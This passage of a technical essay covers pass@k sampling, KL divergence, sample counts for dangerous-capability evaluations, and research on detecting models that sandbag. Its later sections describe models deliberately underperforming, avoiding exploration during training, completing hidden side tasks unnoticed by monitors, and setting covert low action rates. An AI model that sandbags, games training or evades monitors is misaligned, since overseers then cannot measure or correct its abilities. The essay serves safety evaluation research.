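The 226 newly solved problems somewhat overstate the improvement, because another 256 draws from the base models would also have solved some of them. A problem with p = 1/256 that the first 256 draws failed to solve has a 63% chance of being solved by the next 256. The net gain of 188 is the better measure, since it also counts the 38 problems that the base models had solved and the curriculum models did not. The number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350.

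Some of the base models' scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got 20% of single attempts right on MATH500, whereas *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If the low scores came from formatting or a length limit, training could have raised pass@256 without improving the reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, more than the curriculum did.

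Because it uses the teacher's solutions, this experiment tests demonstrations and reinforcement learning together. Yue and colleagues had already found that demonstrations alone can expand the range of problems a model solves. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every k they tested.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because pass@256 mostly distinguishes problems with p well above 1/256 from those with p well below it. Suppose training raises p from 10^−5 to 10^−1. A test with 256 draws would count the problem as newly solved, but 300,000 draws from the base model would have had a 95% chance of solving it. When a base model catches up at k = 256, its successes have probabilities of at least roughly one in a few hundred, so the result gives no evidence about rarer ones. Qu's experiments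 show how training can move this boundary with pass-or-fail rewards alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B's pass@64 rose from 9% to 55% after training on 300 combined examples, with no separate training on the second operation.

### A few decisions

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that base models and those trained with reinforcement learning differ most in the first two tokens of their replies. They made Olmo-3-7B begin its replies with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", without changing its parameters. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%, and the probability of a similar opening in Qwen3-14B from 4% to 58%. These are increases of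 about two and four doublings, and both openings were already common enough before training to appear in any batch of samples.

An opening can also be too rare to find by sampling and still elicit the behavior. Wang and colleagues retrained Olmo from an intermediate stage on data in which they had replaced "okay" with "chicken". The probability of "Okay" after the period and blank line fell from 15% to about 5 × 10^−7. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about six million replies that start with the period and blank line. But when the researchers inserted "Okay" themselves, the model reasoned as before, so p was a very poor measure of ability in this case.

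The opening of a reply matters less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a trained version on 120 AIME problems. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting every base model reply with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

The researchers then built a hybrid in which both models rank the possible next tokens at each step. If they agree on the first choice, the base model samples as usual. If they disagree, the hybrid uses the trained model's first choice. The hybrid took only 4% of its tokens from the trained model but reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

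Four percent of an average 6,200-token reply is still about 250 tokens. Three quarters of the replacements that the researchers examined in successful replies were ordinary changes of wording, and no one knows which of them mattered. Simple rules did not reproduce the effect. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it after certain formulas lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

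At k = 256, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61.5% for each of the two models. Its lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points), but its lead over the base model is less certain. The ranking was the same for a larger pair of models. The trained model's decisions seem to be useful on more problems than it solves on its own, perhaps because the hybrid keeps more of the base model's variety.

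### How training loses good outputs

Huang and colleagues explain how training can make the best outputs rarer even while the average reward rises. In the simplest setting, the model has a separate adjustable score for every possible output, and an output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Each step of plain gradient ascent changes the score in proportion to

(the output's current probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

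Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, a good one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 70%, and worthless ones make up the rest. The average reward is 0.73. The good output's score rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, because the good output is seven times as common. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.76, but the probability of the best output falls from 10% to 9.7%.

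The loss in this example is small, but in other cases it can be exponential. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives a best output in at least one of every six draws on average, so best-of-n would need only a handful of draws. To bring the average reward permanently within ε of the maximum, however, training first has to pass through a stage where the probability of a best output is only about exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c. The average reward barely changes during this stage, and the number of steps needed to leave it is exponential in 1/√ε. Larger batches would not help, because the proof already assumes exact gradients.

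A KL penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong but measure it from a recent version of the model, resetting this reference at intervals. Each stage between resets makes a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. If each stage comes close enough to its ideal result, then for most prompts the model stays at least half as likely as the base model to give a best output. According to Huang and colleagues, ProRL used such resets because the penalty from a fixed reference had come to dominate training. The full guarantees apply to simplified models that learn only a weighting of fixed features, so they suggest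 a cause for the losses at large k but don't prove that it operates in large language models.

### Texts 30 nats away

One argument that training goes beyond sampling is that reinforcement learning regularly produces texts whose probability under the base model is below e^−30. Finding such a text with best-of-n would take about e^30, or 10^13, draws, which is too many to run in practice. At 600 tokens per draw and $1 per million tokens, it would cost about $6.4 billion.

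The first number is weaker evidence than it seems, because any particular long text is improbable. If a base model's own replies have an average negative log-probability of 0.3 nats per token, a typical 1,000-token reply has a probability of e^−300, yet the model produces one like it on every draw. The relevant measure is the KL divergence, but even 30 nats would not show that the behavior is rare, because most of the difference could be in wording.

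Researchers usually publish KL divergences for reasoning models per token. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of these values, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) adds them up when analyzing hybrids of base and trained models. Wang and colleagues found that the divergence stays small after the first two tokens, but even 0.005 nats at each of 6,000 positions would add up to 30 nats. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning moves models less in KL divergence than fine-tuning on examples does.

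The hybrid model's published figures imply a minimum KL divergence from the base model. Wherever the program inserts a token, the base model gives a different token a higher probability, so the inserted token's probability is at most one half. Each insertion therefore adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. With about 250 insertions per reply, the total is at least 170 nats. By the exp(KL) rule, imitating the hybrid's replies would take more than 10^73 draws from the base model. Yet 256 draws were enough for the base model to solve 62% of the problems, against 68% for the hybrid. Nearly all of those 170 nats must come from token choices that don't affect whether the answer is right.

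Training and sampling can also produce different replies at the same reward. Suppose each reply has one score for how convincing it is and another for how accurate it is. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. On average, the most convincing of 1,000 replies scores about 3.2 for convincingness and, because of the correlation, about 2.6 for accuracy. Training on the convincingness score could produce equally convincing replies with an average accuracy score of 0, if it makes replies more persuasive without changing their accuracy.

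KL divergence distinguishes these two outcomes. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base model. Raising average persuasiveness to 3.2 takes 14.6 nats if average accuracy stays the same, but only 5.2 if accuracy is allowed to rise too. A KL penalty therefore favors the result that resembles sampling. The weaker the penalty, the more room there is for training to increase what the checker rewards without increasing what the developer wants.

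## How many samples should a dangerous-capability test draw?

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators try to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They can choose the number of draws by working backwards from the release. Let K be the number of attempts that users will make, and δ the highest acceptable chance that any of them succeeds. The per-sample probability p then has to stay below about δ/K. By the 3/n rule, excluding a higher p with 95% confidence takes

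n ≈ 3K/δ

draws without a single success.

| Attempts after release (K) | Acceptable chance of any success (δ) | p to exclude | Draws without a success | Cost at $10 per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 300 | $3,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 9,500 | 28,000 | $280,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $3 billion |

The last column assumes each attempt costs $10, roughly the average in hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

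With δ at 1%, the test needs 300 times as many attempts as the deployment it covers. A test the same size as the deployment shows very little. After 1,000 attempts without a success, p could still be as high as 0.003, which would give a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. Someone who considered every value of p equally likely before the test would put that chance at 50%.

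*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) expresses the same limit as a change in odds. It defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a feasible number of trials. Suppose p is either one in 10,000 (elevated) or one in a million (acceptable), and an evaluator initially considers both equally likely. After 1,000 trials without the behavior, the evaluator should still assign a 48% probability to the elevated risk. After 30,000 such trials, that probability drops to 5%.

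A strict test can also fail a safe model. If the limit is one in 10,000 and the true p is one in 100,000, 30,000 draws have a 26% chance of producing at least one success. Evaluators can decide in advance to tolerate one success, which raises the number of draws needed to about 47,000. The same model would then pass 92% of the time.

### Users who can check the output

Suppose a model gives a working answer to some dangerous request 1% of the time. Someone trying to break into a computer can test each answer on a copy of the target, so 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one that works. But if someone needs a laboratory procedure and can't tell a good one from a bad one, 300 versions don't help, because whichever one they pick still has a 1% chance of working. A rough check that accepts every working answer and 10% of the others would raise that chance to 9%.

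An attacker who can't rehearse and gets only one try, because a failure would alert the defenders, is in the same position as the person who can't check. The model isn't much help to a single user of this kind unless p is high. But there may be many such users. If 10,000 people each act on one unchecked answer with p = 1/10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. In this case K is the number of people. For users who can check, K is the number of people times the number of retries each can make.

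Hacking and biology differ in this respect, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates. Fable is the public version of the model, and Mythos is a version with fewer safeguards for vetted organizations. In one test, Mythos 5.1 looked for new flaws in open-source software from about 830 starting points and gained full control of a program's execution on 17 of them, or 2%. At that rate, an attacker who doesn't care which program breaks would need about 145 starting points for a 95% chance of at least one success, and could see which attempt had worked.

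In the biology tests, the model's errors included quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Experts can therefore check the model's answers, so a model with the same p is more dangerous when an expert uses it.

### Expensive checks and long tasks

When samples are expensive to check, the number of checks limits an attacker more than the number of draws. Suppose a group can afford 20 laboratory trials. To show that its chance of success is below 1%, evaluators would have to rule out a per-sample success rate p above 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 failed trials. That is 300 times as many trials as the group can afford, and for weapons, evaluators couldn't run them at all. They rely instead on expert ratings, which can vary widely. Two of Anthropic's chemistry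 experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero out of four.

For long tasks, testers must also decide how many tokens to allow per attempt. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. Those 50 million tokens would also allow 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each short attempt had a 5% chance on every task, a user who could check the results would succeed 72% of the time, so retrying would beat one long attempt. But if the model always solved 5% of tasks within 2 million tokens and never solved the rest, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%.

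Some tasks clearly can't be solved in short attempts. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's experiment were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand failures at 10 million tokens each would have put an upper bound of 0.003 on p for attempts of that length, but no bound on p for longer ones. AISI therefore treats a success rate that is still rising at the end of a test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

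AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it would take a skilled person. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. At the price of $8 per million input tokens in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost at least $8,000 before any discount for repeated text. Three hundred such attempts would cost $2.4 million and, if all of them failed, would rule out only values of p above 1%.

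Evaluators can use fewer samples if they measure a task in stages. ExploitBench, one of the hacking benchmarks in Anthropic's tests, splits exploiting a software flaw into 16 steps in five tiers. Suppose a model passes each of five stages 20% of the time. A complete attempt would succeed once in 3,125 tries on average, so 1,000 complete attempts would have only a 27% chance of including a success. If evaluators instead ran 200 attempts at each stage, for the same total of 1,000, they could multiply the five pass rates to estimate p to within about 32%. They would have to assume that success at one stage doesn't depend on how the model got through the earlier ones. They could also use the stage results to estimate how many stage attempts an attacker who can check and retry each stage would need, which is about 25 on average in this example.

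Evaluators also need to state what they count as one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can submit up to 999 answers in a run of 5 to 30 million tokens. A second model ends the run if three submissions in a row are essentially the same. Ten such runs can contain thousands of guesses, compared with ten guesses if each run had one submission.

### More draws or better elicitation

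Drawing more samples doesn't change p, but a better prompt, better tools or fine-tuning can raise it. A prompt that raises p from 10^−6 to 10^−2 lowers −ln p by ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats. It cuts the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from 3 million to 300, and the cost at $10 per draw from $30 million to $3,000.

Measuring other methods in nats makes them comparable. In AISI's example of longer attempts, using 25 times as many tokens (3.2 nats) raises p sixfold (1.8 nats). The best paraphrase that Angell and colleagues found for one harmful request raised its estimated probability by about 12 nats, with almost no extra compute. Other interventions do little. When Mythos 5.1 stopped early on ExploitBench, Anthropic's software told it to keep trying, which raised its average from 11.8 to 12.6 of the 16 steps.

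Attackers can also gain from a better prompt. Suppose evaluators draw 300,000 samples with their own prompt, see no successes, and rule out a per-sample success probability above 10^−5. An attacker whose prompt is 9.2 nats better, which multiplies that probability by about 10,000, could still succeed 10% of the time. To bound the attacker's success rate at 10^−5 by sampling alone, the evaluators would need three billion draws without a success. They therefore have to allow for stronger attackers mostly by improving their own elicitation.

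A bound from sampling holds only for the prompts, tools and model version that produced the samples. If a model refuses a request 1,000 times, the evaluators have measured its willingness rather than its ability, so developers often test a *helpful-only* version, trained without the usual refusals. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign, the finished model refused the tasks, but the helpful-only version produced results.

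*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates how much dangerous ability such refusals hide. It multiplies a model's rate of answering dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that require similar knowledge. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the gap between models with and without safeguards widened as the models got larger. The estimate is too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones.

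Product safeguards can change which model replies. On most interfaces, requests to Fable 5.1 go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when a filter flags them as possible hacking. The filters flagged Anthropic's hacking tests so consistently that Fable's results were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. An outsider who drew a million samples through the public product would mostly be bounding how often the older model produces the behavior.

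### When elicitation bounds risk

Evaluators who want to turn a test result into an upper limit on risk have to argue that they elicited the ability at least as well as anyone or anything will after release. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines how they could do so and separates two purposes of elicitation. In *human-bounding elicitation*, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. In *generalization-bounding elicitation*, an altered model stands in for the released one, in case something in deployment unlocks behavior that didn't appear in the tests. In both cases, the stand-in has to be at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

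For human misuse, the argument is that a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more expertise than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. This no longer holds if someone publishes a better way to prompt or fine-tune models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can then repeat the test and respond. It can't do so once it has published the model's parameters, and no test team can try every method that future research might produce.

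Redwood Research considers the second purpose harder and discusses two methods for it. One is to prompt a helpful-only model. Evaluators list the reasons the model might do worse when tested than when deployed, such as an aversion to harm, a habit of imitating mediocre human answers, or *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). Helpful-only training should remove any of these that also appear in ordinary training tasks. It may not remove sandbagging that the model confines to a few crucial tests, so evaluators have to argue separately that this is unlikely. They can point out that the model is unable to work out such a strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it doesn't fail easy questions while solving hard ones.

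The first of these points is now much weaker. Redwood Research was writing about models that could barely reason about deception, whereas Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, although Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging. Trends don't help much for abilities that have no established trend, such as fooling a program that reads the model's internal activations.

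A helpful-only model can't give an upper limit on the finished model's capabilities if it is weaker than the finished model. In Anthropic's tests, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that this version's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's. Anthropic kept its conclusions because the finished model had similar weaknesses, but modestly lowered its confidence in them.

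The other method is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This gives a bound if a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, if the training penalizes underperformance, and if the penalty removes it.

Redwood Research describes how each condition can fail. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on five, and the model sandbags only on the task about colluding with other models. Half of all random splits put that task in the test set, so the model is never trained on the task it sandbags. A model may recognize text that it didn't write. It could then imitate human demonstrations in training and still underperform when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to splice human text into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose text comes next.

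The penalty can fail when people cannot recognize or demonstrate the model's best work. A model's best strategy may also differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to work like a person could therefore make it perform worse, and evaluators would underestimate its abilities.

Even a correct penalty may leave some underperformance. If a model sandbags on one training task in 1,000, the average error hardly changes, so training does little to correct it. This matters if success on any one task would be dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model can also avoid trying the strategies that training would reward. Redwood Research suggests that people can often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try. It also expects that a few examples would usually remove simple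 sandbagging. Researchers have tested this on specially built models, with as little as a single demonstration.

Redwood Research accepts imperfect elicitation if evaluators leave a safety margin. For instance, if fine-tuning raises p to 1% and evaluators believe attackers could do at most three times better, they should plan for 3%. The factor of three, or 1.1 nats, is a judgment about attackers, and more sampling would not make it more certain.

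### What evaluators did in 2026

Published tests of dangerous capabilities draw far fewer samples per task than these calculations require. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 five times on each of ExploitBench's 41 software flaws, with and without the prompt to keep trying, for 410 runs in total. It also ran the model five times on each of 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser, and eight times on a task that involved designing RNA sequences. After five failures in a row, p could still be as high as 45%, and after eight it could be as high as 31%.

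These tests are large enough to show that an ability is present. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 245 of 250 runs and a full exploit in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs. Anthropic mostly reports averages and counts rather than pass@k, though one ExploitBench figure combines three randomly chosen runs per flaw.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds require a model to succeed reliably. One test asks the model to design DNA fragments that get past the security screening of companies that make DNA to order. The lower of the test's two levels of concern requires a design that meets all five criteria for each of ten viruses. Mythos 5.1 produced such a design for only one virus, and only once. This kind of threshold suits the risk from users who can't check whether a design works, but a user who can check needs only one success. The test itself checks designs poorly, and Anthropic warns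 that some that pass would not work. It plans to stop using the test.

Anthropic allows for weak elicitation by being cautious rather than by adding a numerical margin. It treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards. A developer that assumes an ability is present no longer needs an upper limit on p for that ability. The same is true of hacking by GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI (2026) has placed at the "Critical" level of its safety framework.

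For the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", and its tests of everyday safety at the lowest setting, which most users get. Maximum effort often, but not always, brings out the most ability. In LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Evaluators who want an upper bound have to try several settings and use the highest rate.

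METR, a nonprofit that tests models before release, relies less and less on its own samples. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Repeating those 38 tasks would not have helped. For Mythos 5.1, METR used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, plus a few tests of its own over ten business days. For Claude Opus 5.5, it had the same amount of time and used five tasks. METR's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot.

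AISI puts more effort into longer attempts. It now tests models at several token limits and tries to find the limit beyond which they can't solve any new tasks. It acknowledges that its March experiment had too few repeats to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also recommends a measure from the security company Irregular, *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and p = 1%, the cost per success is $1,000. This cost typically falls at first as the token limit rises, then increases once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. An attacker with a reliable checker can succeed most cheaply by using the token limit where cost per success is lowest.

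Tests of everyday safety also commonly use a few attempts per task. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents ordinary requests that would have harmful side effects, and counts a task as passed only if none of five attempts crosses a safety boundary. This is stricter than averaging the results of the attempts, but an agent that crosses a boundary in 1% of attempts at every task would still pass about 95% of tasks.

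Developers rarely have to show that their elicitation is as good as an attacker's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes this among its criteria for grading developers' safety policies. One policy scored 50% on this criterion. Its developer had promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and software tools to avoid underestimating its models, but gave no evidence that these would match attackers' efforts.

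## Can repeated sampling expose a model that underperforms on purpose?

A failed attempt is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. When a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, its per-sample probability p depends on its policy as well as its ability. Suppose the model makes a real attempt with probability w, succeeds at a real attempt with probability a, and never succeeds otherwise. Then

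p = w × a.

An honest model always tries (w = 1), so an upper limit on p, its overall success rate, is also an upper limit on a, its success rate when it tries. A sandbagging model may have a low p only because w, the probability that it tries, is low. A model that always tries and succeeds once in a million attempts has the same p as one that tries once in a million and always succeeds. Drawing more samples cannot distinguish the two, though the second is far more dangerous if something after release leads it to try every time.

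### A thousand failures

Suppose a model either can't do a task, so that p = 0, or is sandbagging with p = 10^−6. A model that can't do the task is certain to fail 1,000 times in a row, and the sandbagging model has a (1 − 10^−6)^1000, or 99.9%, chance of doing the same. The ratio of these probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 1.001. An evaluator who initially considered both explanations equally likely should now give inability a probability of 50.025%.

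Raising the ratio to 20 takes about three million failures. If the sandbagging model instead succeeded 1% of the time, 1,000 failures would favor inability by about 23,000 to 1. Fairly few samples can therefore rule out sandbagging by a model that still succeeds 1% of the time, but not by one that almost never succeeds. A single success would rule out p = 0, provided the checker is right. It wouldn't prove sandbagging, because an honest model with a very weak ability also succeeds occasionally.

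Models have some control over how often they give an answer. In 2024, researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer "A" in a stated percentage of 100 separate queries and "B" in the rest. Both roughly matched the percentages without access to their other answers, and GPT-4 came closer. Both did worse when asked to get a stated percentage of simple sums right, and the results seemed to depend heavily on the wording of the request. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some newer models can keep to requested rates below one in 10,000, though only by reasoning in text that a monitor could read.

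The 3/n rule still works for a model that misbehaves at a fixed low rate, because that rate, p, is the same in the test and after release. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the bound applies only to its rate of misbehavior during the test.

### When failures are evidence of ability

Multiple-choice questions are an exception, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of four-option questions right, while a model that knows the answers and avoids them gets fewer right. Each wrong answer favors deliberate avoidance over guessing by a factor of 1/0.75, and 11 wrong answers in a row favor it by more than 20 to 1. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect patients who feign memory loss.

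The questions have to be different, since an honest model with a mistaken belief would give the same wrong answer to one question every time. The test also misses sandbagging that doesn't involve avoiding the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Llama-3-8B followed an instruction to underperform mostly by favoring certain answer positions, whatever the options said. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that always picks the same position scores exactly at chance.

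Evaluators can do better if they already know how able the model is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) combines two checks on models told to underperform. The first flags implausible patterns of right and wrong answers, given how hard each question is, at a threshold that also flags 10% of honest runs. The second compares the model's score on 40 questions with its past ability. The pattern check caught most models that underperformed selectively but only 35% of those that underperformed uniformly. The comparison with past ability caught 84% of the uniform group, and together the checks detected 94 to 97% of sandbagging runs. But the second check needs an honest earlier score, which evaluators don't have for a new ability or one the model has always hidden.

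### One demonstration instead of a million draws

If evaluators can train the model, they may not need to wait for a success. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models built to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The password lets researchers measure the hidden ability, which they can't do with a real model. They can then try to recover that ability without the password and compare the result with the original measurement.

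Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution carries more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

A demonstration can replace so many draws because it supplies the output that a search would have to find. The success probability p is the sum of the probabilities B(y) of all successful outputs y. Its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, is

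∇p = p × (average of ∇ ln B(y) over successful outputs).

Reinforcement learning estimates this gradient from the model's own draws. If p is 10^−6, only about one draw in a million succeeds. Fine-tuning on a successful demonstration y* follows ∇ ln B(y*), without the factor p, so the first update already makes y* more likely.

This explains how training makes one solution likely, but not why the model then solves other problems. One example can't teach a model to program, but it can change whether the model tries, a decision that all the problems share. Suppose the odds that the model tries are one to a million on every problem. If training on one demonstration multiplies those odds by 100 million, the model tries 99% of the time on all of them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.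 They also found that training on poor answers, like those the locked models already gave, slightly improved performance on two of four tasks. So some of the recovery may come from disturbing whatever suppresses the ability, rather than from seeing a correct answer.

The quality of the demonstrations matters. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their full ability. Evaluators would face the same problem if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of anyone who could write demonstrations for it.

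Evaluators might still be able to recognize good answers, in which case they can use reinforcement learning. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, the model wrote 640 answers per round for 50 rounds and trained on the best tenth each time. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but only when the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from. When the locked model produced random tokens, it never produced a success to reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that models can be trained to avoid exploring during reinforcement learning, which makes it less effective at eliciting hidden abilities, although demonstrations quickly recovered the ability.

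Training a model on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning may help when supervisors are weaker than the model. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that this combination reliably recovered hidden ability in mathematics, science and programming. According to the summary published by MATS, an AI safety research program, reinforcement learning alone almost always led the models to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and demonstrations alone were not enough when the supervisor was much weaker. The combination also depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. If it can, it may perform well in training and sandbag again afterward.

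### The auditing games

Recovering an ability is a different task from finding out whether a model was hiding one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested both with two teams. The red team prepared five models, two password-locked and three honest. Some models, including honest ones, had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how many there were. It could compare them with a small model it knew to be honest.

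In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but not train the models. In the second it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune on a few demonstrations. These are the probabilities of sandbagging it gave:

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
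| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one, which probably pushed the numbers toward the extremes. Even so, the blue team got only one model right in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

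Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. It also succeeded on many questions, so its p wasn't close to zero. More draws would have given a more precise estimate of its success rate, but wouldn't have shown that the rate could be higher. The blue team made the opposite error with Yew, a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected more of a model that size, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

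Prompting misled the team further. Besides standard techniques, it tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for improvements that an honest model wouldn't show. But honest models often improved as much as Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. With so many combinations of prompt, model and test, the team struggled to draw enough samples to distinguish real improvements from chance.

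Asking the models directly didn't work either, because the sandbagging models gave incriminating answers no more often than the honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely implied that it sandbagged in its answers to 3 of 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 6 of 11 wrong.

The most useful method in the first phase was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, used here to look for signs of deception. Its scores were high for Cedar on many tests, but also whenever Baobab used double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it.

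Fine-tuning on one correct answer from Claude fully restored Cedar's performance. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks. It had trained Oak on other tests, seen no improvement in hacking, and wrongly become less suspicious of it. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a single hacking demonstration, its score rose by 35 percentage points. So one demonstration was enough for both models, but Oak's had to come from the test it was sandbagging.

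### Why recovery doesn't prove sandbagging

Honest models also improved after training on one demonstration. Baobab gained ten percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and the small reference model gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated game. Most of Oak's 35-point gain came from something other than removing the sandbagging, since its password raised its hacking score by only 13 points.

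A large gain after training is weak evidence of sandbagging if few models sandbag. Suppose that 1% of models sandbag, and that training produces a large gain in 90% of sandbagging models and 20% of honest ones. A model that shows a large gain has only about a 4% chance of having sandbagged. This matters little to an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, because training has brought out the ability in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the test's task to remove any sandbagging, instead of first trying to prove that it exists. They still consider detection important, because a model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways.

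Training isn't always possible. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often lack the access needed to train the model, and that nobody can write a perfect demonstration for some open-ended tasks.

### Noise and attention heads

Another approach is to add noise to the model's parameters and see whether it improves. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to all of a model's parameters and gradually increased their size. Noise should make an honest model worse, but it may damage the sandbagging before it damages the ability. In the main experiments, the best accuracy at any noise level was at most 1.07 times the accuracy without noise for honest models, and between 1.2 and 10.3 times for models instructed to underperform. The ratio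 was 2.7 for the one password-locked model they tested.

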